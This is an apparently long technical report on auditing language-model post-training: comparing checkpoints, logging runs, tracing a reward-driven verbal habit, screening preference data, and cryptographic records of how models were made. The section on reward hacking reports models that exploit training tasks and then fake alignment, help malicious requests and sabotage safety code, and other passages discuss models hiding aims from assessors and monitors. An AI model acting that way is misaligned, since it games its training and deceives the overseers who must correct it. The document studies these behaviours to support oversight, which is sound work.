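| Method | What an inspector needs besides the two models | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
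| WeightWatch | ordinary conversations to set the normal ranges | 40 comparisons per layer for each token |
| TRACE | examples of harmful, refusing and harmless answers | 12 to 24 short fine-tuning runs for each base model |
| Stage-wise diffing | the fine-tuning data and a dictionary for the original model | four further rounds of dictionary training |
| Crosscoder | a large, varied collection of text | training a new dictionary on both models |
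| Delta-Crosscoder | the same, plus answers from both models | about 200 million tokens through both models |

WeightWatch takes the least effort for a single comparison. TRACE takes less effort per checkpoint the more it is used, because the same references work for every checkpoint made from the same base model. It also works with only part of a file. When Bao and colleagues examined a quarter of the layers, evenly spaced, the rank correlation with the harmful share was still at least 0.968.

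Dictionary methods need more computing resources because they process so much text. A layer with 4,096 activations at 16 bits each produces about 8 kilobytes per token, so storing the activations for 200 million tokens from each of two models would take about 3.3 terabytes. That covers only one layer, which may not show a change that mainly affects other layers. Computing activations as they are needed avoids the storage, but every new pair of checkpoints still needs a new crosscoder.

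Methods that subtract weights also require both models to have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and size of layers. Fine-tuning normally keeps the architecture the same. But a student model is often smaller than its teacher, in which case their weight matrices have different shapes and can't be subtracted. Crosscoders can still compare the two because they need only the activations each model produces on the same text.

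## Watching the training data, the rewards and the run

Comparing two checkpoints can show that a model has changed, but developers still have to work out why. Another view is that they should look for the cause directly, in the training data, the rewards and the text the model writes during training. A developer who notices a faulty reward on the first day can correct it and restart the run, instead of discovering the resulting habit months later, when they may already have trained the next model on this one's answers.

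### What to log while a stage runs

Standard software for fine-tuning plots the training loss, the loss on held-out examples and the size of the weight updates' raw signal, the gradient norm. In *The post-training instrument cluster* (2025), von Csefalvay argues that these are too few. He describes commercial runs in which the quality of a model's answers collapsed while its loss was still falling and its gradient norm looked normal. A fuller log, especially for reinforcement learning, would include:

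| Measurement | What a change can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, split by component | which part of the reward the model is learning to earn | a habit that raises several components slightly |
| KL divergence from the starting checkpoint | how far the model has moved overall | rare behaviours |
| Output length | padding, endless repetition or shortened reasoning | new content in answers of the same length |
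| Entropy | a model settling on one way of answering | whether that answer is any good |
| Gradient norm, split by layer | unstable training, corrupted data or layers that have stopped learning | which behaviour the model is learning |
| Frequency of chosen behaviours | growth in those behaviours | anything nobody counts |

Splitting the reward matters because the total can rise while an important part falls. Suppose the reward is a correctness score plus half of a style score. If correctness falls from 0.60 to 0.55 and style rises from 0.40 to 0.60, the total rises from 0.80 to 0.85. The run appears to be improving, although the model is making more mistakes. OpenAI suspected that something similar happened in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

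KL divergence covers every behaviour at once, but a rare behaviour adds very little to it. If an odd habit goes from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 100 and nothing else changes, the divergence of the new model from the old one is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014

for a whole answer. The three-token example that introduced KL divergence had 0.085 at a single token. A tenfold increase in the habit would therefore be invisible on a chart of the total.

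Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an entropy of about 0.83. If training moves the probabilities to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy drops to 0.11. A model with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time. In reinforcement learning, all the answers in a group then tend to get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that prompt. Von Csefalvay applies the same formula to attention, the weights that set how much a layer draws on each earlier token. The result is zero when all the weight is on one token and log n when it is spread equally over n tokens.

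The gradient measures how strongly each weight affects the loss. Two layers with gradient norms of 3 and 4 have a combined norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, but so do two layers with norms of 0 and 5, one of which has stopped learning. Von Csefalvay therefore recommends logging the distribution of gradients in each part of the network. He also suggests checking for corrupted data or other faults if the highest of the last ten recorded losses is more than twice the average of earlier ones.

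None of these numbers replaces reading what the model writes. Von Csefalvay's example program samples answers to three fixed prompts every 500 steps. These samples are enough to reveal repetition or a broken format, but far too few to reveal a rare habit. Counting words in all the text from a reinforcement learning run takes little effort by comparison, and the developer doesn't have to choose the words in advance. Deciding which increases to investigate is harder, because testing 50,000 words at the 5 per cent threshold would produce about 2,500 false alarms. The developer would have to rank the words by the size of the increase and check whether the increases continue.

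### How OpenAI traced its creature words

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), on a verbal habit in its GPT-5 models, is one of the few detailed public accounts of tracing a behaviour in a commercial system to a reward. It dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was especially worried.

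The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis split the traffic by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's manner. The "Nerdy" personality instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

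(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instruction explained some of this, since a playful model will use more whimsical metaphors. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

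Even a small bonus like this can add up. If the style reward gives 0.8 to an answer with a goblin in it and 0.6 to each of three answers without one, the goblin answer's advantage is 0.15. Training then makes that answer slightly more likely, and the same happens in the next group that contains a goblin answer.

OpenAI had applied this reward only under the Nerdy instruction, yet the habit also appeared without it. The researchers therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training, with and without the instruction. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instruction started much lower.

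Reusing the model's answers as training data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model learns a verbal tic from a reward, writes answers containing it, and learns it again from those answers. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A wider search identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

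OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. This was too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, and the company added an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

OpenAI could trace the habit because it had four kinds of record: user traffic labelled by personality, saved answers from reinforcement learning with a separate score for each reward, samples from successive points in training, and searchable fine-tuning data. If it had kept only total rewards and finished models, it could have measured the habit but would have struggled to connect it to one reward. The cause still took months to find because no evaluation score fell, no training metric jumped, and a single "little goblin" in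 an answer is harmless. OpenAI measured how much the words had increased in its first investigation, but found the link to one personality only in its second.

The account is persuasive, but it doesn't include the most direct test, which would be training the same model again without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the bonus, only how often it was positive. Goodfire used retraining as a check in *probe based data attribution*, a study of harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. It ranked the preference data by likely contribution to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 examples or swapped their chosen and rejected answers, and then repeated that training stage from the same checkpoint. This is feasible for an open model of moderate size, but much more expensive for a model like GPT-5.5.

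### Reading preference data before training

OpenAI examined its rewards after users had met the result. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict such results before training, using Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. Their reasoning starts from a standard result about training with a KL penalty. If π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible final model satisfies

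π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

for an answer y to a prompt x. Suppose a goblin adds 0.1 to the reward by accident and β is 0.05. The final model will then favour answers with goblins by a factor of e², or about 7.4, over equally good answers without them. Anything that distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones can receive a bonus like this, whether or not the developer cares about it.

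To find these distinguishing concepts, Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations. They ran the preference data through both and grouped features that tend to be active together. In one version of the method, a program first sorts the pairs of answers by topic, ignoring which answer was chosen. For each topic and group of features, it then calculates how much more often the features appear in chosen answers than in rejected ones, and subtracts the same difference for the rest of the dataset.

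For example, suppose refusal features appear in 10 per cent of chosen answers and 60 per cent of rejected ones when the topic is crime fiction, a difference of −0.50. Elsewhere in the dataset, the figures are 20 and 22 per cent, a difference of −0.02. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.48, which suggests that using this data will train the model not to refuse requests that mention crime fiction. The subtraction corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and so having more features of every kind. The program also discards any result whose sign differs between two halves of the data, but this is a weak filter, since pure noise would pass it half the time.

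A second version groups the pairs by features of the prompt instead. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless ones, which a single average could not do.

The researchers then ran preference training and compared the results with the predictions. Predictions from the first version accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much different features changed (R² = 0.9), and those from the second accounted for 58 per cent. Many of the second version's prompt groups each made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data (about 260 of 260,000 pairs), which is often too little to change the model noticeably. Both tests used prompts from Dolci, so the 90 per cent figure may not hold for the different prompts that users write.

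Some of the predictions concerned behaviour that few people would test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes requests for stories in which characters relax in a pond, break wind and kill the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene and the rejected ones were polite refusals, and after training the model wrote such stories eagerly. It also flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although its overall sycophancy score barely changed. Training had taught it what a helpful answer looks like, so it offered many more web links on sensitive topics, but almost all of them were invented.

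Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of preventing the model from learning an unwanted concept:

- Data filtering removes examples, or single tokens, that express the concept.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score s for the concept from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs. A larger λ penalises it more.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops it afterwards. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the request instead of learning it as a general habit.
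- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training, which leaves the weights less reason to learn it.

| Unwanted effect | Result of the interventions |
|---|---|
| Goblins that the researchers planted in 5 per cent of the data | all four methods greatly reduced mentions |
| Compliance with harmful requests | reward shaping worked most consistently across four models; inoculation prompting gave no consistent benefit |
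| Heavy formatting, such as bold text and emoji | token filtering and reward shaping worked best, but targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced others too |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | a partial but statistically significant reduction |
| Flattery about physics, the odd fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions | lower on average, but not by a statistically significant amount |

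Before the interventions, the planted goblins appeared in about half of the model's answers to a set of ordinary test questions. The experiment shows that the methods can remove a known habit. It is weaker evidence that they can find an unknown one, because the researchers computed the direction for each planted trait from examples they had written to display it. Goodfire does report that its method could also identify the goblins. The company is building these techniques into a product, so independent replication would be valuable.

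The results for real data were weaker because its concepts overlap. A model can hardly learn to flatter people less about physics without changing how it flatters people in general, and the data contained few clear examples of general flattery. After Bhalla and colleagues filtered the fan fiction out of the preference data, training still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for the previous training stage. A developer who inspects only the stage in which a behaviour grew can therefore miss part of the cause.

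*Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler way to screen data when the developer can name the trait of concern, such as sycophancy. A program averages a model's activations over answers that display the trait and subtracts the average over answers that don't. The difference is the trait's persona vector, v. To screen a training example, the program measures how far the activations a for the example's answer extend along v, a·v/‖v‖, and compares the result with the same measurement for the model's own answer to the same prompt.

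Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. A training answer with activations (2, 1) extends (6 + 4)/5 = 2 along v, and the model's own answer, with activations (1, 0.5), extends (3 + 2)/5 = 1. The training answer is more sycophantic than the model's own, so training on it is likely to make the model more sycophantic. Chen and colleagues found that such differences predicted changes in a model's traits after fine-tuning, and proposed using the differences to flag whole datasets or single examples.

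This comparison is easier to run than the search through Dolci, but it would not have found the fish stories unless someone had first made a vector for them. *where do llm values come from* raises the same objection to a related method, which predicts unintended effects only for behaviours that the developer already knows to test. Bhalla and colleagues easily made a model more playful using the recipe for persona vectors. As they increased λ, playfulness rose steadily and general ability fell roughly in proportion.

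### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Screening a dataset has limited use in reinforcement learning because the model writes its own training text. The model may learn to earn a reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may make a program exit before its tests can fail.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to get rewards by cheating on its training tasks. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning that they knew a model could exploit. Its scores on unrelated tests of misbehaviour rose sharply when it learned to exploit the tasks. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious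 requests and tried to sabotage code for safety research, although the training rewarded none of these things.

That timing is useful to anyone watching a run, because a count of exploited tasks would have shown the change as it began. A developer could then have run wider tests on the checkpoints from just before and just after. The total reward would have been misleading, because it rises when a model finds a successful trick. Waiting until the end would have been riskier, because safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks in which it acted as an agent.

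The researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses and taught the model about the tricks beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary run. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tasks was acceptable, the model kept exploiting them but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared, which suggests that the meaning a model attaches to a trick matters. The same technique, inoculation prompting, gave Bhalla and colleagues no consistent benefit for harmful requests, so a developer can't assume that it will work for every problem.

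### Outside assessment and safety cases

Developers have more reason to investigate faults that make a model less useful than faults that don't. Some safety researchers therefore want independent assessors to examine training runs as well as finished models. They worry mainly about models that secretly pursue their own aims. Such a model might reveal itself early in training, while it is still learning what goes undetected, and be much harder to catch once training has penalised its clumsier attempts. Dhoot's small study of Olmo 3 gives some support for examining training runs, since the model became less open between two training stages about following a planted hint.

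Another reason to examine the whole run is that developers may retrain a model repeatedly to fix the same problem. Suppose a developer tests a model for deception, finds some, adds training examples to discourage it and tests again, perhaps ten times. The final score may be good because the model is honest, or because the developer kept adjusting the model until it passed that test. An assessor would need a log of the attempts to judge which is more likely.

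An assessor could start with modest access, by sending the developer tests to run on intermediate checkpoints. The assessor would learn more by inspecting the data and rewards, and by reading a record of what the developer noticed during the run and how it responded. This work need not delay a release, because it can happen during training. The case for it is still partly speculative. Nobody has a proven test for a capable model that hides its aims, and assessors can't easily develop one without access to the runs they want to assess. For a fault that is easy to provoke, such as using slurs, testing the final model is enough.

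OpenAI has proposed a more formal process, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, applies safety cases, a practice from safety-critical industries, to training. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

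The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the technical measures. AI agents and people would review training datasets, and developers would adjust graders to penalise attempts to cheat. Automated graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since rewarding or punishing it could teach the model to hide what it is doing. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which the run must stop. They would store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them.

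According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a second member of staff would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to reply. Any senior reviewer could veto the run, and auditors would have enough access to check the claims. After a serious incident, researchers would look for the cause by removing parts of the training or sampling again from points during it, and the company would publish what they found.

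IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports a proposal that training systems should make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, including as a source of training data or as a grader. A record of these uses would have helped directly with the creature words, because OpenAI could have listed the datasets containing GPT-5.4's answers as soon as it suspected the Nerdy reward. But OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and a fault can also enter through supervised fine-tuning, distillation or quantisation.

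By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The reviewers with a veto are still its own executives, who also want the model finished. A headline beside 卜's article reports that OpenAI will let third parties assess safety during training, which would be a better check if they can see the evidence behind each case.

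OpenAI has since suggested that all developers prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI favours defining the levels partly by perplexity, which is e to the power of the average next-token loss. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

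### Volume, confidentiality and harmless-looking data

A large run produces far more text than anyone can read. For example, 1,000 training steps with 1,000 answers each and 5,000 tokens per answer produce 5 billion tokens. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need more than 30 years to read them, but at about four bytes per token they fit into 20 gigabytes. Storing everything and searching it later is therefore easy, and doing so allowed OpenAI to investigate creature words that nobody had thought to count at the time.

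Watching for problems as they happen costs more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (August 2026) described a system in which small classifiers check a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this added 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. That is a substantial expense, but the system shows that volume alone doesn't rule out monitoring. False alarms may be the greater burden. If a classifier wrongly flags one answer in 1,000, the million answers in the example above would produce 1,000 false alarms. OpenAI expects staff to pause the affected activity if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes.

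Confidentiality is harder to overcome. Because Ai2 publishes its preference data, checkpoints and training recipes, Goodfire could trace harmful compliance to individual examples, and could change one part of the pipeline and compare the result with an official checkpoint. Commercial developers count the same material among their most valuable secrets. As a compromise, assessors could work on the developer's own computers, or send grading instructions and receive only scores. They could also begin with an old run, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. However, assessors who see only scores would find it difficult to notice an unexpected problem, and a developer could leave out inconvenient data unless the assessors could confirm that the set was complete.

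The most fundamental objection is that the cause may not be visible in the data. Some habits may not come from particular examples, if nearly any set of assistant-style answers can bring them out. A student model may also pick up a teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. Even the order of the examples can matter. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained a small network on modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face, changing only the order of the examples. The network reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on new problems with two fixed sequences, but only 0.30 per cent with fresh shuffling each time.

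This is a single researcher's result on a toy task, and developers normally shuffle their data, which makes most effects of order cancel out. The effect would matter most if a person or another AI system could choose the order. An inspector could read every example and find nothing wrong, so a complete log of a run has to include the order in which the model saw its data.

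## Keeping an audit trail that others can verify

Suppose an assessor reads a model's training data, tests the finished checkpoint and finds nothing wrong. The developer then publishes a 4-bit copy. The assessor's findings apply to that copy only if someone can show that it was made from the tested checkpoint, and that the checkpoint was trained on the data the assessor read.

The same problem affects every method of comparing two checkpoints. TRACE, for example, scores a checkpoint by how its weights differ from its base model's, so an auditor with the wrong base model would get a meaningless result.

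### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash, even for a 14-gigabyte checkpoint. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same file by comparing hashes.

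A digital signature shows who endorsed a hash. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An attestation is a signed statement of how someone made a file, tied to that file's hash. If a developer signs the statement "I made file 3fa8 by fine-tuning file 7c1e", nobody can later pass it off as a statement about another file. But the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true.

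A long training run produces many records, and a Merkle tree summarises them in one hash. It combines the records' hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only the root remains. For four records a, b, c and d:

root = H( H( H(a) ‖ H(b) ) ‖ H( H(c) ‖ H(d) ) )

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. To prove that c is in the tree, the developer supplies c, the hash of d and the combined hash of a and b. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a tree with a million records needs about 20 hashes.

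An append-only log uses a Merkle tree so that people can add entries but can't change old ones without changing the root hash. This protects records only after the developer has published the root hash. It can't show that the records were true or complete before then.

### A sample record for three stages

Suppose a company fine-tunes a 7B model on customer-service replies, distils the result into a smaller student and quantises the student to 4 bits. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists the facts that a training record should contain. The example below adapts that list, using invented hashes shortened to four characters.

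| Entry | Fine-tuning | Distillation | Quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | 7c1e | 3fa8 (teacher), b20d (student's starting weights) | e95b |
| Data version | 51d0 (replies) | 8e77 (prompts and teacher's answers) | c3f2 (importance matrix) |
| Code commit | 0b9a | 0b9e | 4d16 |
| Settings | learning rate, batch size, number of steps | the same, plus the distillation loss | format of each weight matrix |
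| Seed | 17 | 42 | none |
| Environment | software versions, graphics processor, driver | software versions, graphics processor, driver | software version, compiler and its settings, processor |
| Evaluation results | f610 | 92ce | 1d83 |
| Output | 3fa8 | e95b | 60b4 |
| Previous record | none | d802 | 5a7f |

A code commit identifies an exact version of the source code. The seed is the number that starts the program's random choices, including the order of the training examples. An importance matrix contains statistics, collected by running the model on sample text, that show which weights need the most accurate rounding.

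Each stage's output is listed as a parent in the next stage's record. A user who downloads the final file can compute its hash, find 60b4 in the last record and follow the chain back to 7c1e. The last row gives the hash of the previous record, so the company can't rewrite the fine-tuning record without breaking the link from the distillation record.

One missing entry can make much of this record impossible to verify. Without the parent's hash in the last column, the company could test one student model and publish a compressed copy of another. Nobody could tell whether the run used the examples that an assessor screened if the hash of the data were missing. This matters especially for distillation, because if the company saves the prompts but not the teacher's answers, running the teacher again will usually produce different answers.

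If the seed is missing, nobody can reconstruct the order of the examples. If the code or settings are missing, nobody can repeat the stage. Evaluation results are of little use unless their file includes the hash of the tested checkpoint, since a good score might come from an earlier version. If the environment entry is missing, an outsider who repeats the stage and gets a different file can't tell whether the company misreported something or the two computers rounded differently.

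### Making records harder to fake

The company could still fill in every row with false information and sign it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that makes this harder by collecting the record automatically. A program runs alongside the training software and hashes every file that enters or leaves a stage. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that other software can't read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement of which code is running there.

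At the end of the stage, the program signs the record with a key generated inside this environment. The record includes the hash of each input's attestation, which links the records into a chain. The program sends the signed record to an append-only log. A verifier checks the signatures and file hashes, confirms that the expected code ran, and follows the chain back as far as necessary.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on fine-tuning BERT (an older and much smaller language model) and on a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests, training took less than 8 per cent longer. Their prototype relies on protection built into Intel's main processors, but most of the arithmetic in training large models runs on graphics processors, where this kind of attestation is less mature. Outsiders must also trust the chip maker and the log's operators, and the design doesn't cover physical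 attacks on the hardware.

Records have more effect if organisations refuse files that lack them. Tan and colleagues propose a gate that checks each model, dataset or software package before it enters a company's training or deployment systems, then allows, blocks or quarantines it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The gate quarantines the file and lists what its supplier would have to fix. Their position paper reports no measurements, but they plan to record delays, false alarms and how often staff grant exceptions. A valid signature lets the gate confirm who made a claim about a model, but not whether the claim is true.

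Both schemes can treat a whole dataset as a single file. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that logs whether each example in a dataset was for training or testing and when the program used it. FG-Trac regularly publishes the log's Merkle root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can quietly rewrite. A patient whose brain scan was in the training data could then find out when the program used it.

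FG-Trac also estimates how training on one example, j, affects the model's loss on another, i:

influence(j → i) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, j)

θ_c stands for the weights at saved checkpoint c, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. If the two gradients at one checkpoint are (2, 1) and (1, 3), that checkpoint contributes 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. A positive total means that training on j tends to lower the loss on i as well. In a test on 60,000 small photographs, one picture of a deer had scores between 8.85 and 12.14 for other deer and about −1.6 for frogs, cats and horses.

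Each pass through those photographs took less than 2 per cent longer with FG-Trac. The log reached about 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, or roughly 200 bytes per photograph per pass. At that rate, logging Olmo 3 7B's pretraining in passages of 1,000 tokens would take about 1.2 terabytes, which is a manageable amount. Calculating the influence scores is a bigger obstacle, because a single gradient for a 7B model has 7 billion entries. On two sets of brain scans, logging and gradient calculations made each pass take 2.5 and 2.9 times as long.

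Chen and colleagues could retrieve the history of every photograph, and the recomputed roots matched the published ones. This shows that nobody had altered the log since the roots were published. They acknowledge that this check does not protect against an operator who bypasses the logging.

### Proving a training step without revealing it

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a calculation was done correctly without relying on the operator's honesty or on special hardware. The developer first publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the weights and data without revealing them, and then proves that a stated calculation on those weights and data gives a stated result.

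Much of that calculation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without adding up all its terms. For example, if f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1, the four values of f are 1, 1, 3 and 6, so the developer claims a total of 11.

1. The developer adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 2 + 7x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
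2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 30. The developer sends f(4, y) = 9 + 12y. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 30, which they do: 9 + 21.
3. The verifier picks a random number for y, say 5, which gives 9 + 60 = 69, and checks that f(4, 5) is also 69.

A developer who claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false line in the first step. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the false line would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x, and the developer would have to send another false line in the next step. The last check would then almost always fail. In real proofs, x is drawn from an enormous set of numbers, so the chance of escaping detection is negligible. A sum of 4,096 terms needs only 12 rounds. When f contains hidden weights, the verifier can't calculate the last value, so the developer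 reveals it with a proof that it agrees with the commitment.

For exponentials and some other functions that don't fit this method easily, the developer proves that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed table.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, built proofs of this kind for low-rank fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proofs cover the model's predictions, the gradients and the changes to the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving each training step takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. (Taotao Wang worked on both papers.) A short run of 1,000 steps would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof of a single step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on one graphics processor only because the program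 handles one layer at a time.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove more of the record. The proof shows that the finished model was produced from a named starting model, using a committed dataset and declared settings. It can also show that training kept to a quota, such as a maximum share of examples from one source. The method combines the proofs for all the training steps into one that takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. The reported time to produce the proofs is 17 to 31 seconds per step. The proofs require simplified arithmetic, and fine-tuning with it made the model's perplexity 2 to 3 per cent worse.

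Xia and colleagues caution that published overheads are not directly comparable, because the tests used different hardware, settings and security levels. The paper by Akgül and colleagues contains long digressions on unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, which is another reason to wait for someone to reproduce its results.

Proving how a checkpoint performs takes less computation than proving how it was produced. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test questions. The developer then proves the model's loss on those questions, and can't adjust the model to suit them or substitute a better one. The computation needed doesn't depend on the length of training. On 512 tokens, the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

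An auditor could use this method to compare secret checkpoints from before and after a stage, but not to find out what data the stage used. The proof covers a copy of the model with its weights converted to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the model users get.

Xia and colleagues also describe alternatives to proofs of training that require less computation. Several companies can run the same job and let a referee settle any disagreement, which works if at least one company is honest and the job is repeatable. An auditor can also rerun short stretches of training between saved checkpoints, though this gives only statistical evidence that the developer followed the stated process.

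| Approach | What it can prove | Reported cost | What an outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | which files entered and left each stage, and which code ran | under 8% more training time | the chip maker, the log's operators and the verifiers |
| Gate proposed by Tan and colleagues | who signed the claims about a file | not measured | the people who signed them and the organisation running the gate |
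| FG-Trac | that nobody has changed the log of each example since publication | from under 2% more time to 2.9 times as long | the operator, to log everything truthfully |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning | that each step followed the declared calculation on the committed data | 17 seconds to about 4 minutes per step | the cryptography and the software that expresses training as a proof |

At these prices, automatic records backed by hardware are more practical for most developers. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for short, low-rank fine-tuning runs where the customer has a strong reason to distrust the company doing the work.

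### An audit of 198 quantised models

Quantisation should be the easiest stage to verify, because anyone with the original weights can often repeat it on an ordinary computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reports an audit of popular models in GGUF, the file format of the Olmo 3 copies from LM Studio Community. In August 2026, the researchers selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF pages on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no model weights, leaving 198 pages from 61 publishers.

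The researchers examined one file from each of 198 pages, and none of the pages passed. To pass, a page had to give outsiders a way to obtain the original weights and any importance matrix, and had to identify the quantisation software's version and build environment.

On 148 pages, only the software and environment details were missing. GGUF has no standard field for them, so no file could have passed on its built-in information alone. The researchers therefore searched the written descriptions too. Nineteen descriptions gave the version of llama.cpp, a popular program for quantising and running models, but none stated the compiler or type of processor used to build the quantisation program. The result of 0 out of 198 reflects missing records and doesn't mean that the files are impossible to reproduce.

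The environment matters because many GGUF formats don't simply divide by the largest weight in a group. The program searches for the scale s that minimises an error such as

Σ_i m_i (w_i − s n_i)²

where w_i is an original weight, n_i is the whole number stored for it and m_i is its importance. Two scales can be almost equally good, and a tiny rounding difference then determines which one the program chooses. A different scale can change many stored numbers at once.

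Such differences can arise from whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product first, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0088.

In the researchers' tests, the standard compiler settings combined the two operations on an ARM computer but not on one with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs. Starting from the same weights, the two computers produced different files in three of the four formats tested. When the researchers turned off the combined operation, all four formats matched. The change had almost no effect on quality, with a perplexity of 10.750 instead of 10.744, a difference that could easily be noise.

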